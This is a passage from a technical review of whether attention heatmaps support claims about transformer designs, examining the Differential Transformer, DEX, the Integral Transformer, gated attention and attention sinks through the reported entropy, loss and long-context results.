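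The size of a gain can also depend on how good the original model was. In Nozawa and colleagues' experiments, the additional objectives improved the overlap with object outlines by 13.8 points in a model without register tokens, but by only 3.6 points in a model with them. Both models improved, but someone who saw only the first result would have greatly overestimated the gain in the second model.

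### Making the claim testable

In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), Morcos and Leavitt argue that researchers rely too much on visual methods that feel convincing. They warn that inspecting pictures encourages cherry-picking, deliberate or not, and can reinforce what the researcher already believes, like a Rorschach test. They recommend stating hypotheses that a definite result could refute.

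They illustrate this with claims about neurons that respond to a particular feature, such as curves. The claim that such neurons are the "foundation" of a network is too vague to test. The claim that they exist is testable but is little evidence that the network needs them. A better claim is that accuracy will fall when someone removes them. The strongest version is that accuracy will fall mainly on images containing the feature, in proportion to how selective the neurons are. This version also includes a comparison with a rival explanation, that the information is spread over many neurons.

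The same reasoning applies to attention. "The new design attends to what matters" is close to the vague claim, and a heatmap with one bright cell supports only the claim that such rows exist. A much stronger hypothesis would name the measurements in advance:

- On texts with one relevant passage, the new design gives that passage a larger share of its heads' output than the old one does, averaged over all heads and five seeds.
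- Reducing that share to the old level removes most of the gain in accuracy.
- On texts where no single passage matters, the gain is small or absent.

The second prediction needs care because altering a trained model can exaggerate how much the task requires the altered part, as with the translation networks. In earlier research, Morcos and Leavitt had dealt with this by penalizing networks during training for having neurons that respond selectively to one class of image. The networks largely worked without such neurons, and some performed better.

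Researchers could do the same with attention by training the new design with a penalty that keeps its entropy near that of the old one. If the benefit survived, the sharper or broader heatmaps would not be necessary for it. AEM, one of the methods that Ye and colleagues compare with theirs, already uses a training term that flattens attention. The old design would need the same kind of penalty as a control, since a penalty can also affect performance in ways unrelated to the attention pattern.

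### Using heatmaps for leads and faults

A heatmap can be useful without supporting a claim about a mechanism. In *Attention Is Not All You Need for Diffraction*, Baggett, Friedman and colleagues (2026) trained transformers to identify the symmetry of crystals from the peaks in their X-ray patterns. Missing peaks are important clues, and small peaks can help distinguish one symmetry from another. The attention maps covered small peaks as well as large ones, while comparable maps of an older type of network concentrated on the tallest. This is consistent with the transformers using the subtler evidence, but Baggett and colleagues call them "qualitative diagnostics", partly because the maps came from earlier models and not the final one.

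They then used a later model to make maps for six patterns, three it had classified correctly and three it had assigned to a lower symmetry. In the errors, somewhat more attention fell between the peaks, where missing peaks would be. The researchers describe the difference as modest and draw no conclusion about how the model works. Six cases could hardly support one, since even if all three errors had scored higher than all three correct cases, chance alone would produce that result one time in 20.

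In the same study, accuracy rose without any change in attention. Baggett and colleagues divided the model's scores for all 99 symmetry classes by 5 before combining them with information about how common each class is. Accuracy on 325 real mineral patterns rose from 2.2% to 9.5%. They did not change the model's parameters, so its attention heatmaps stayed the same. They chose 5 using the same 325 patterns, so the gain may be somewhat smaller on new data.

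The best argument for heatmaps is that they can reveal problems nobody thought to measure. Ye and colleagues plotted the attention on one tumour slide at several points during training and found that it kept moving from one set of tiles to another. They measured the difference between successive maps and found similar instability in four methods on two sets of slides. They designed an anchor to correct it, and this anchor produced most of their improvement when they added it to other methods.

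Average heatmaps also exposed a fault in one of Nozawa and colleagues' models. When they used only the objective that hides a region, a single patch in the top left corner became very bright. That model was also much worse at locating objects without labels, with a success rate of 42.0% on one dataset compared with 58.6% for the original. Using both objectives removed the bright patch and raised the rate to 61.6%. The heatmap showed the researchers where to look for a cause, but it does not prove that the patch was responsible for the poor result.

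Morcos and Leavitt allow for this use, noting that a visual method does not have to test a hypothesis itself if it suggests one that researchers can test in another way. A heatmap can also refute a claim that is broad enough. One accurate heatmap with a sink would disprove the claim that a design never produces attention sinks, but a page of heatmaps without sinks would not prove it.

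## The Differential Transformer: the sparse picture and the later measurements

The Differential Transformer is a good case for testing whether attention heatmaps are evidence that an architecture works better, because two other research groups have trained it and measured how its heads distribute their weight. Their measurements seem to contradict the sparse picture in the paper that introduced it.

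### Subtracting one attention map from another

A team from Microsoft Research and Tsinghua University proposed the design in *Differential Transformer*. Each head has two sets of queries and keys but one set of values. It calculates two ordinary attention maps and subtracts a multiple of the second from the first:

DiffAttn(X) = [softmax(Q₁K₁ᵀ / √d) − λ softmax(Q₂K₂ᵀ / √d)] V

Each layer has its own learned factor λ, which starts training at 0.2 in the first layer and close to 0.8 in the deepest ones. Each head is twice the usual size, so the team halved the number of heads to keep the models comparable. After the subtraction, the model rescales each head's output vector to a standard length, a step called per-head normalization.

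The team compares the subtraction to noise-cancelling headphones. If both maps give similar weights to irrelevant tokens, the subtraction removes most of that weight, while a token that only the first map favours keeps most of its weight. The table shows an invented row of five tokens with λ at 0.8.

| Token | First map | Second map | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of text | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
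| Answer | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.26 |
| Each of three others | 0.10 | 0.15 | −0.02 |

The final weights sum to 0.20, or 1 − λ, and three of them are negative. A weight is exactly zero only if the second map gives the token 1.25 times the weight the first does. A token with equal weights in both maps keeps a fifth of its weight. Cang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *DINT Transformer*, attribute numerical instability to the lack of strict row normalization and add a term based on each token's importance across the whole text.

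### The picture and the table behind it

"Differential Transformer" (2024) opens with a figure that plots attention to an answer placed among many documents. The figure labels the ordinary model's signal-to-noise ratio as low and the new model's as high. The paper calls the weight on irrelevant text "attention noise" and concludes that subtracting one attention map from another cancels this noise and produces sparse attention.

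"Differential Transformer" does not report entropy or the share of near-zero weights, which would have tested the claim of sparsity directly. Its numerical evidence comes from a retrieval task. The text contains several "needles", sentences that each assign a magic number to a city, and the model has to give the number for a particular city. A table shows the attention to the answer and to the noise, for answers at five positions in the text.

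| Position of answer | Ordinary: answer | Ordinary: noise | Differential: answer | Differential: noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.03 | 0.51 | 0.27 | 0.01 |
| 25% | 0.03 | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| 50% | 0.03 | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.02 |
| 75% | 0.07 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 0.02 |
| End | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.01 |

The answer receives roughly four to ten times as much attention in the differential model. The paper calls these scores "normalized" but gives no formula, and the formula matters because the weights can be negative. In the five-token example, dividing by the sum of the weights would give the answer a score of 1.30, while dividing by the sum of their absolute values would give it 0.81.

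The ratio of the weight on the answer to the weight on the noise avoids part of this problem, since rescaling a row does not change it. When the answer is at the end of the text, the ordinary model gives the noise about five times as much weight as the answer, while the differential model gives the answer 40 times as much weight as the noise. Rounding or the choice of scale is unlikely to explain a difference that large.

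Negative weights make the noise score harder to interpret. Suppose 4,000 irrelevant tokens have weights of magnitude 0.0001, half of them positive and half negative. The weights sum to zero, but their absolute values add up to 0.4. A noise score of 0.01 could therefore mean that the absolute values have a small sum or that positive and negative weights cancel, and the row would be sparse only in the first case.

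The scores also do not account for much of the weight. If they are shares of a row that sums to one, between 0.42 and 0.46 of the ordinary model's weight falls on neither the answer nor the noise, compared with between 0.59 and 0.72 of the differential model's. This remaining weight could be on the question, the first token or something else. The table is good evidence that the new model favours the answer over the surrounding text, but it cannot show how concentrated the whole row is.

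### How much better the model performs

The performance results do not depend on the heatmaps. With one needle in a text of about 4,000 tokens, both models found the number every time. With six needles and two cities to look up, the differential model's accuracy was 0.85 and the ordinary model's was 0.55. Each score averages 250 trials, so chance in the choice of trials is very unlikely to explain the gap.

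The team then extended both models to texts of up to 64,000 tokens, hid eight needles in each text and asked for one. *Differential Transformer* reports that at the full length, average accuracy was 86% for the differential model and 52% for the ordinary one. But when the answer was at the start of a text of about 32,000 tokens, the ordinary model was right 88% of the time and the differential model only 44%.

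In general language modelling, the advantage is smaller but still useful. *Differential Transformer* fits curves to the results of models with up to 13 billion parameters and estimates that a differential model needs about 65% of the parameters or training tokens of an ordinary one to reach the same loss (the logarithm of perplexity). The paper also tests which parts of the design produce the advantage, using models with 1.4 billion parameters.

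| Model | Per-head normalization | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 16 heads | No | 3.087 |
| Ordinary, 8 wider heads | No | 3.088 |
| Ordinary, 8 wider heads | Yes | 3.086 |
| Differential, 8 heads | Yes | 3.062 |
| Differential, 8 heads | No | 3.122 |

The drop from 3.087 to 3.062 lowers perplexity from about 21.9 to 21.4. The team credits the subtraction, because neither halving the number of heads nor adding normalization helped the ordinary model much. But without normalization, the differential model's perplexity was about 22.7, worse than the ordinary model's, which the team attributes to unstable training. The benefit therefore came from subtraction and normalization together. An attention heatmap shows only the subtraction, because the normalization acts on the output after the weights have been applied.

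### Kong and colleagues: fewer near-zero weights

Kong, Jang and Kwak (2025), in *Understanding Differential Transformer Unchains Pretrained Self-Attentions*, could not examine the original models because the Differential Transformer team had not released the parameters. They instead trained a differential model with 0.4 billion parameters on about 30 billion tokens, and an ordinary model on the same data.

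Except in the bottom layers, the differential heads had fewer weights close to zero than the ordinary ones. Their entropy was also higher. Kong and colleagues handled negative weights by taking absolute values and dividing by their total. They also measured the two maps inside each head before the subtraction, when all the weights are still positive. These maps also had higher entropy than ordinary attention, so the greater spread is not just a product of how the researchers handled the signs.

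The count of near-zero weights is a little less reliable, because the same cut-off can be stricter for one design than for the other. The weights in an ordinary row always sum to 1, while the absolute weights in a differential row can sum to anything between 1 − λ and 1 + λ.

Kong and colleagues did find signs of the cancellation that the 2024 paper describes. The two maps in a head were very similar overall but differed more on the 5% of tokens with the highest weights. Subtraction therefore removes much of what the maps share and keeps more of what distinguishes those tokens. But it also leaves many small weights, a substantial fraction of them negative, where the sparse picture would have zeros.

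*NDT* (2026) rejects the idea of cancellation. It proposes that attention components help by specializing in different aspects of a text, and that a model should combine the components instead of subtracting them. The similarity that Kong and colleagues measured is evidence against this explanation of the original design, but a design built for specialization might still work.

#### Three other explanations for the benefit

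Kong and colleagues give three reasons for the design's success, one of which is that negative weights let a head mark a token as irrelevant or misleading. In one example, the correct continuation was the recipient's name. The differential model gave a negative weight to John, the giver, while the ordinary model gave John a high positive weight and had to filter out the information later. This use of negative weights is plausible, but the evidence for it is a few selected heatmaps.

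Second, the Differential Transformer's heads are less redundant. Within a layer, their attention maps and outputs were less alike than in the ordinary model. Kong and colleagues ruled out fewer, wider heads as the cause by training an ordinary model with half as many heads, each twice as wide, which did not reduce the similarity. They did not test whether reducing redundancy improves predictions.

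An experiment supports the third explanation, easier optimization. When Kong and colleagues replaced the learned λ with a fixed one, training became less stable and most of the improvement in the shape of the loss surface disappeared. This is evidence that λ matters to training, although changing how λ behaves also changes the attention maps.

Kong and colleagues took their measurements on a small model that had barely benefited from the differential design. Across 11 language tasks, the differential model averaged 42.9% and the ordinary model 42.4%, and both scored close to chance on several tasks. Kong and colleagues acknowledge that a larger model or different data could produce different attention patterns.

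### Kobyzev and colleagues: the trouble with subtracting a minimum

*Integral Transformer* (Kobyzev, Ghaddar and colleagues, 2025) also found that ordinary attention had the lowest entropy and that differential attention was among the most diffuse. The paper measured the last row of attention on 1,600 texts in models with 125 million parameters. This result is much weaker than it looks because of how the paper handles negative weights.

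Before calculating entropy, they subtracted the smallest weight in each row from every weight and divided by the new total. This barely affects an ordinary row, where the smallest weight is usually close to zero, but a single negative weight can make a differential row look almost even. Suppose a row of 100 tokens has a weight of 0.30 on one token, −0.10 on another and zero on the other 98. Subtracting −0.10 raises each zero to 0.10.

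| Treatment of the row | Share of the top token | Entropy | Equivalent number of even tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute values | 0.75 | 0.56 | 1.8 |
| Minimum subtracted | 0.04 | 4.57 | 97 |

Only two tokens in this row have any weight, yet the second method gives it nearly the highest possible entropy. Rows with clearly negative weights may well be common, because in the same differential model an average of 41% of the heads' weights on the start-of-text token were negative. The agreement between the two studies is therefore weaker evidence than it appears, and the evidence for greater spread comes mainly from Kong and colleagues.

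Kobyzev and colleagues provide better evidence about where the attention goes. They measured attention in models with 1.2 billion parameters, sorting tokens into four groups: content words; function words; special tokens and punctuation; and numbers and symbols. The ordinary model gave the most attention to special tokens and punctuation. The differential model moved much of this attention to the other three groups. The researchers passed the averages through a softmax, which compresses the differences between groups without changing which comes first, so the sizes of the plotted shares are hard to interpret.

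#### Small gains and a failed retest

Their 1.2-billion-parameter models averaged 47.2% on eight tasks with ordinary attention and 47.6% with differential attention in the upper half of the layers. Differential attention scored higher on seven of the eight tasks, but mostly by tiny margins. More than half of the average gain came from MMLU, where the score rose from 23.1% to 25.0%, which is the score expected from guessing on its four-option questions.

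Kobyzev and colleagues' results on longer texts contradict those of the 2024 paper. The original team tested 100 samples from each of three question-answering datasets (Qasper, HotpotQA and 2WikiMQA) and found that the differential model was 7 to 11 percentage points more accurate than the ordinary one on all three. Kobyzev and colleagues found that the differential model scored lower on the same three datasets, and on 11 of 16 overall.

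The original team judged answers with GPT-4o and used models trained on texts of about 4,000 tokens. Kobyzev and colleagues instead measured overlap with reference answers and extended their models' context from 2,000 to 8,000 tokens without further training. Many of their scores were below 10 out of 100, so neither model was doing the tasks well. The retest is therefore weak evidence that the original result was wrong, but it suggests that the advantage depends on the training and testing methods.

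#### The Integral Transformer

Kobyzev and colleagues built their own design because they doubted that a model should remove attention to special tokens altogether. The Integral Transformer splits each head's queries and keys into S shorter sets, averages the logits from all of them and applies a single softmax:

weights = softmax[(1/S) Σₛ QₛKₛᵀ / √dₕ]

Here dₕ is the length of one of the shorter vectors, and S was 8 in the main experiments. The weights stay positive and sum to one. The design had the highest average score, 48.9%, and its entropy was usually between those of ordinary and differential attention. Kobyzev and colleagues conclude that moderate spread seems best.

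Adding the dot products of eight pairs of short vectors gives the same number as one dot product of the same vectors joined end to end. The Integral Transformer's head is therefore an ordinary head whose logits are divided by a further √8, or about 2.8, apart from possible differences in how the model encodes position. Smaller logits spread the weights, so some of the extra spread was there before training began. The learned matrices could also grow until they cancelled the factor, so an ordinary head can produce the same patterns. If the higher score is a real effect of the design, it probably comes from how the model trains.

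### Can a head favour the answer and still be more diffuse?

The original table and the later entropy measurements can both be right. The following explanation is an inference that nobody has tested on one pair of models. Ordinary heads may have low entropy because they concentrate on attention sinks. A differential head could take weight away from the sink, give some of it to the answer and scatter the rest. The accompanying table shows two invented rows of 1,000 tokens, using absolute values for the differential head.

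| | Ordinary head | Differential head |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the sink | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| Weight on the answer | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Total on the other 998 tokens | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| Entropy | 2.47 | 5.28 |
| Entropy without the sink | 6.21 | 5.35 |

The differential head gives six times as much weight to the answer, but its entropy is more than twice as high. If the positive weights on the other 998 tokens summed to 0.33 and the negative ones to -0.32, their signed total would be only 0.01, much like the noise scores in the 2024 paper. A plot of the answer and the noise would then show a sharp peak on a flat background, even though the row is diffuse when measured by entropy.

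Leaving out the sink reverses the order, so researchers could test the explanation by measuring the entropy of both designs on the retrieval task, first including sinks and then excluding them. If ordinary attention still had lower entropy with its sinks excluded, concentration on sinks could not explain the difference.

Kobyzev and colleagues found less attention to special tokens in the differential model, as the sink explanation requires. This does not settle the matter, because differential attention also produced smaller logits, which make maps more diffuse whether or not a head has a sink. In the original team's models, the largest logit was 318 with ordinary attention and 39 with differential attention, and the medians were 5.4 and 3.3. The two explanations may overlap, because the very large logits in the ordinary model could belong to sinks.

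Kong and colleagues also compared the attention weights of a differential model with those of an ordinary one, layer by layer, and found that the absolute values matched much better than the signed values. The two designs therefore give large weights to many of the same tokens, but sometimes with opposite signs. A heatmap of absolute values would hide the difference in sign, and one that drew negative weights as zero would make the differential head look much sparser than it is.

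### DEX: subtraction without a new attention map

Training a differential model from scratch is expensive, so Kong and colleagues developed a way to adapt an existing model, which they call DEX. It leaves the softmax alone and subtracts something from the head's output instead:

O′ = O − λO W_D

O is the ordinary output, AV, where A is the matrix of attention weights. The model learns the matrix W_D during a short period of further training. λ starts at zero and rises gradually, so the change does not disrupt what the model already does. The method works best when applied to half of the heads in each layer, and choosing those with the highest entropy gave better results (64.2% on 11 tasks) than choosing those with the lowest (62.8%).

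DEX raised a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's average score on 11 tasks from 60.2% to 64.2%. The best of several standard methods of further training on the same data reached 61.9%. Nine tenths of DEX's gain came from two tasks. On one of them, WSC, which asks whether a pronoun refers to a given noun, the score rose from 37.5% to 63.5%.

Kong and colleagues attribute the WSC result to better handling of wrong candidates for the pronoun, but the improvement could also reflect a change in the model's default answer. Several other models in the study scored exactly 36.5% on this yes-or-no task, as they would if they always gave the same answer. Always giving the opposite answer would score 63.5%.

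The retrieval results are more directly comparable with those of the original design. With eight needles, accuracy rose from 66.9% to 78.3%. The lower figure is from the model before further training, so the extra training may account for some of the gain.

DEX is revealing because its formula does not allow a new kind of attention pattern. Substituting AV for O gives

O′ = AV(I − λW_D)

where I is the identity matrix. The attention weights in A are still positive and still sum to one. The next step in the layer multiplies the output by another learned matrix, and anyone could merge I − λW_D into that matrix after training. The result would be an ordinary transformer with the same heatmaps and the same answers. Whatever DEX improves, it does so without the negative weights that Kong and colleagues consider one of the original design's main strengths.

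Kong and colleagues nevertheless report that attention to the answer rose from 0.06 to 0.19. They inferred these "effective" weights from the new output, O′, by finding the matrix X that most closely reproduces it when multiplied by the original value vectors, V. A second method of calculating X gave similar results.

However, a long text has many more tokens than a value vector has entries, so many different matrices give the same output. The calculation picks one by a mathematical rule, and the model never uses that matrix. A heatmap of X would illustrate how DEX changes the output, but not where any head attends.

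### What changed in January 2026

Four of the seven original researchers have since revised the design. *Differential Transformer V2* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2026) changes how the heads share information, how the model sets λ and what happens to the output.

The new version doubles the number of queries and keeps the number of keys and values the same. Each subtraction pairs two query heads that share keys and values. This adds some parameters, but the model generates text as fast as an ordinary Transformer, whereas the original version could be slower because it had to load its values twice. When Ye and colleagues paired heads that did not share keys and values, training became unstable and the loss rose.

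Ye and colleagues also removed per-head normalization, without which the 2024 model had performed worse than an ordinary one. They did so because of how normalization affects diffuse heads. If a head spreads its weight evenly over n tokens with uncorrelated value vectors of length 1, its output has length 1/√n. For 8,192 tokens, normalization has to multiply that output by about 90 to restore its length. They found that this amplification caused very large training signals and instability in big models.

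The original design therefore gave diffuse and concentrated heads outputs of the same magnitude, even though a diffuse head averaged thousands of tokens and a concentrated head nearly copied a single token. A heatmap of the weights would not have shown this amplification.

In the new version, the model calculates λ separately for every token and head and keeps it between 0 and 1. A head can now make its output almost zero by producing two similar maps and setting λ close to 1. An ordinary head cannot do this with its attention weights alone, because they must sum to one. That constraint is a common explanation for attention sinks, and Ye and colleagues say that relaxing it can help eliminate them.

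Ye and colleagues tested the design on large models, including one with 30 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active at a time. After a trillion training tokens, the loss was 0.02 to 0.03 lower than with ordinary attention, about the same advantage as in the 1.4-billion-parameter models of 2024. Training also had fewer spikes. An ordinary model with 50% more heads, which gave it the same number of parameters as the new design, still had a higher loss. These results were interim, and the team promised a formal report after completing the experiments.

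The claim about sparsity has changed too. In 2024, the team wrote that attention becomes "much sparser", but in 2026 Ye and colleagues describe it as "comparable to the baseline", with smaller logits. They now emphasize stable training and control over the size of a head's output. They also point out that an ordinary transformer could in theory learn the same subtraction by giving two heads exactly opposite output matrices, though they assume this is difficult to learn in practice. If they are right, the design's main advantage is that it makes a useful computation easier to learn.

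### Which parts of the heatmap argument hold

Inferring a claim about a design from a pair of heatmaps requires five premises, and whether the first two hold depends on which difference the reader has in mind. The shift of attention towards the answer appears at all five positions tested and is too large to dismiss. In the one small model where researchers counted near-zero weights, the counts did not support the claim that the design makes attention sparser in general. The two claims were easy to confuse because the opening figure seemed to show both.

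There is fairly good evidence that the design changes where attention falls. The original team and Kobyzev et al. each trained both kinds of model under closely matched conditions and found large differences. Neither group reports how much attention varies between random seeds, but the differences are much larger than the small gaps in most test scores.

It is less certain whether the difference changes what the heads pass on. A weight of 0.40 on the answer probably contributes more than a weight of 0.09, but this depends on the value vectors, the signs of the other weights and, in the first version, the normalization. None of these groups measured contribution weights for both designs. Measuring them would be especially useful for the ordinary model's noise, because if much of that noise falls on tokens with short value vectors, it did little harm before the differential model cancelled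 it.

The final premise, that focusing on the answer produces the benefit, has the weakest support. When the answer was at the end of the text, the ordinary model gave it an attention score of 0.09, compared with 0.40 in the differential model. Yet in the test with eight needles, both models found answers there every time, at every length from 8,000 to 64,000 tokens. The attention scores may come from shorter texts, but a score of about 0.09 seems to have been enough to find the answer. Greater focus could still matter for answers in the middle, where the ordinary model's attention was lower and its accuracy fell.

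The losses of the 1.4-billion-parameter models also suggest that retrieval is only part of the explanation. The team separated tokens that complete a phrase seen earlier in the text, which a model can predict by attending to the earlier copy, from all other tokens. The loss fell from 0.898 to 0.880 on the repeated phrases and from 3.272 to 3.247 on the other tokens. The relative improvement was larger for the repeated phrases, as the focus account predicts. But the absolute improvement was larger for the other tokens, which had no earlier copy for a sharper head to attend to.

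## Gated attention and the removal of attention sinks

The second version of the Differential Transformer lets a head make its output almost zero by subtracting two similar maps. Gated attention does the same with a single multiplication. Its effect is also easier to judge from heatmaps, because only one column visibly fades, and the paper on the design reports that column's weight for seven versions of the model.

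### A volume control after the weighted sum

Qiu and colleagues put a gate between a head's weighted sum of value vectors and the layer's output matrix:

Y′ = Y ⊙ σ(XW)

Y holds the weighted sums, and X holds the vectors of the current positions as they enter the layer. W is a learned matrix, σ converts each number to a value between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. In the elementwise version, each head has 128 gate values at every position, one for each entry of its output. In the headwise version, each head has a single gate value at every position, which scales its whole output.

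The attention weights of a gated head still sum to one, but the head no longer needs a sink to keep its output small. Suppose the value vectors of the ordinary tokens in one row of the heatmap have a weighted average of r. A head that puts 0.95 of its weight on a sink with a value vector of zero outputs 0.05r. A head that puts no weight on the sink and has a gate value of 0.05 also outputs 0.05r. Only the first head's heatmap has a bright column at the sink, although both heads have the same output.

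Softmax-1, which adds one to the softmax denominator, is closely related to gated attention. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) proves that adding exp(b) to the denominator is the same as multiplying every ordinary attention weight by σ(L − b), where L is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the row's logits. Softmax-1 is the case b = 0. The factor σ(L − b) acts as a gate, but it depends only on the logits, whereas Qiu and colleagues' gate has its own matrix and can close regardless of the logits.

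A heatmap of a gated model doesn't show the effect of the gate, so a bright cell may contribute very little. The elementwise gate had an average value of 0.116. Qiu and colleagues found that the gate reduced the average size of the entries in the heads' outputs from 0.71 to 0.05, close to the size in the ordinary model. They suggest that the gate may do much the same filtering as a sink.

### The fading column

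The main comparison used models with 15 billion parameters, about 2.5 billion of them active per token, trained on 400 billion tokens. Averaged over layers, the first token received 46.7% of the attention in the ordinary model and 4.8% in the model with the elementwise gate. In layer 21, its share dropped from 83% to 4%.

Softmax weights sum to one, so the weight removed from the sink went to the other tokens, whose combined share rose from 53.3% to 95.2%. In the final layer, the ordinary model already tended to attend to individual tokens, and the gated model did so more strongly, so the maps are not diffuse in general. Qiu and colleagues do not report entropy, so it is unclear whether the average row became more or less concentrated.

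These figures are averages over heads and test texts, which makes them much better evidence than a chosen pair of heatmaps. The gated model also predicts text better, with a perplexity of 5.761 against 6.026 for the ordinary model. Extra parameters explain little of this improvement. The elementwise gate adds 201 million parameters, but using the same number for 16 more query heads per layer lowered perplexity only to 5.953. The headwise gate adds just 1.6 million and reached 5.792.

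In models with 1.7 billion parameters, the gate lowered perplexity by 0.8% to 3.6% at the same learning rate, compared with 4.4% in the larger models. The researchers kept the smaller models' parameter count constant by narrowing another part of the network. Some of the benefit comes from steadier training. At a high learning rate, the ordinary 48-layer model's perplexity rose to 9.195, while the gated model's was 7.325.

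### Does perplexity follow the sink?

Qiu and colleagues also trained weaker forms of the gate, so readers can check whether models with smaller sinks predict better. The last column of the table gives each model's improvement in perplexity as a share of the improvement from the elementwise gate.

| Gate | Weight on first token | Average gate value | Perplexity | Share of best gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
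| None | 0.467 | – | 6.026 | 0% |
| Elementwise | 0.048 | 0.116 | 5.761 | 100% |
| Headwise | 0.073 | 0.172 | 5.792 | 88% |
| Head-shared (same values for all heads) | 0.301 | 0.271 | 5.801 | 85% |
| Value gate (acts on value vectors before the sum) | 0.297 | 0.221 | 5.820 | 78% |
| Input-independent (same values for every text) | 0.364 | 0.335 | 5.917 | 41% |
| Non-sparse (values limited to between 0.5 and 1) | 0.451 | 0.653 | 5.900 | 48% |

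Models with smaller sinks tend to have lower perplexity, with a rank correlation of 0.93 across the seven rows. But most of the benefit is available without removing the sink. The head-shared and value gates achieve 85% and 78% of the best gain with about 30% of the attention still on the first token, which would show as an obvious sink in a heatmap. The non-sparse gate achieves almost half the gain while leaving the sink nearly as large as before.

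The remaining association has another possible explanation. The six gated models rank in exactly the same order by average gate value, by weight on the first token, and by the largest values in the vectors that pass between layers. A gate that closes more often could improve predictions and also make sinks unnecessary, even if losing the sink did not itself help. Because the three measurements rise and fall together across all seven models, the comparison cannot show which one matters.

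Qiu and colleagues attribute the lower perplexity to the gate's non-linearity and sparsity, not to the missing sink. In an ordinary head, the value and output matrices act one after the other, so they could merge into a single matrix of limited rank. A non-linear gate between them lets the head compute more than that single matrix could. A gate placed after the output matrix, where it cannot do this, left perplexity at 6.017. Sparsity here means that most gate values are near zero and depend on the current token.

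Per-head normalization also puts a non-linearity between the two matrices, and it lowered perplexity to 5.847 without a gate, which is two thirds of the best gain. The same normalization barely helped an ordinary model in the Differential Transformer experiments, so its value seems to depend on the rest of the setup.

Small differences in the table are weak evidence, because the paper reports no repeated runs. Wang (2026), in *Abstention and Noise Filtering*, compared three pairs of 350-million-parameter models, with and without another mechanism that removes sinks, and found improvements in loss of 0.001, 0.003 and 0.027. The gap between the elementwise and head-shared gates in the table amounts to about 0.007. Qiu and colleagues' models are far larger and trained for longer, which may make their results less variable, but one run of each isn't enough to tell.

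The test scores are noisier still. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the value gate scores 51.33 in the ablation table, but what appears to be the same model scores 53.97 in another table in the same paper. That difference is larger than the elementwise gate's 2.35-point advantage over the ordinary model. Only the elementwise and headwise gates beat the ordinary model by more than a point in the ablation table, but given this discrepancy, that is weak evidence that losing the sink matters for reasoning.

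### Keeping the sink and improving anyway

Wang trained models designed to separate the two effects. At each size, from 10 to 350 million parameters, Wang trained several versions on the same data in the same order, with three seeds for each version. One version has a "sink logit", the form of softmax-1 with a learned offset for each head, which OpenAI uses in its gpt-oss models. The sink logit lets attention weight go to a phantom key with no value vector. Another version has a value gate computed from each value vector alone.

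At 124 million parameters, the ordinary model put 6.0% of its attention on the first token. The sink logit cut this to 0.5% and lowered the loss by 0.005. With the value gate it was 7.1%, and the loss fell by 0.009. Results vary too much between seeds to say that the value gate is better, but it clearly helped without removing the sink. At 10 million parameters, the sink logit helped more, lowering the loss by 0.019 compared with 0.011 for the value gate.

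The value gate reduces the sink's contribution directly, so a bright column can remain in the heatmap. Suppose a row puts 0.6 of its weight on the first token, where the gate value is 0.02, and 0.4 on other tokens, where it is 0.98. The products are 0.012 and 0.392, so the first token supplies about 3% of the gated weight, though the heatmap still shows 60%. In Wang's ordinary model, the first token's value vector was 0.42 times as long as those of later tokens. In the model with the value gate, that vector had a normal length, and the gate suppressed it instead.

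Wang calls the two mechanisms abstention, which lets a head attend to nothing, and noise filtering, which weakens value vectors that carry irrelevant information. Combining them gave the lowest average loss at every model size. By 350 million parameters, filtering accounted for almost half of the combined benefit. This may explain why the head-shared and value gates in the larger models did so well with their sinks intact, although Wang measured loss only in much smaller models.

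A sink logit can also hide attention weight from a heatmap. The phantom key received more than half of all the attention in a model with 350 million parameters, and it receives 34 to 48% in gpt-oss-20b. A heatmap with one column per token doesn't show the phantom key, so the sink seems to be gone even though much of the weight still goes to that key.

Heatmaps were also a poor guide to robustness. Wang corrupted the shortest quarter of each head's value vectors by adding material from other texts. A model with a gate that closes on short value vectors put 44% of its attention weight on the corrupted tokens, compared with 36% in the ordinary model. It therefore looked more exposed, but its loss rose by only 0.042, compared with 0.110 for the ordinary model. When the corruption was twice as strong, the gated model's loss rose more (4.40 against 2.63), because the added material made the vectors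 long enough to pass the gate. These tests used one seed of each model.

### Long texts

The most impressive difference between gated and ordinary models appears on texts longer than the training texts. Qiu and colleagues took models trained on 3.5 trillion tokens and trained them further on 32,000-token texts. They then used YaRN, which rescales a model's encoding of position, to extend the models' context to 128,000 tokens without more training. The table gives scores on RULER, a set of long-text tests.

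| Text length | Ordinary, before YaRN | Gated, before YaRN | Ordinary, after YaRN | Gated, after YaRN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 88.89 | 90.56 | 82.90 | 88.13 |
| 16,000 | 83.15 | 84.61 | 61.23 | 76.74 |
| 32,000 | 79.50 | 79.77 | 37.94 | 72.88 |
| 64,000 | – | – | 37.51 | 66.60 |
| 128,000 | – | – | 31.65 | 58.82 |

Within the trained range the two models perform almost equally, and Qiu and colleagues accept that sinks may do no harm there. After the context is extended with YaRN, the gated model leads by 35 points at 32,000 tokens, a length both models handled equally well before the extension. Its lead falls to 27 points at 128,000 tokens, because it loses 14 points between the two lengths while the ordinary model loses 6. The gate therefore reduces the harm done by YaRN, but these results don't show that it helps with length itself.

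Qiu and colleagues suggest that the ordinary model relies on sinks to adjust how it distributes attention, and that a sudden change in the encoding of position disrupts this. The gated model controls its output through the gate, which the change does not directly affect. This explanation is plausible, and it would mean that sinks are harmful in this one situation. The researchers acknowledge that they have no rigorous theory of it, and they report no long-text scores for the head-shared or value gates. If a model with one of those gates kept its sink and still handled long text well after YaRN, the missing sink could not be the reason the gated model does so.

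*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* points out that the evidence only covers contexts up to 128,000 tokens and models up to 15 billion parameters, below what developers now deploy. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next uses the gate and has weaker sinks than comparable models, but this doesn't show how an ungated version would have performed.

### Softmax-1: a similar picture with a smaller gain

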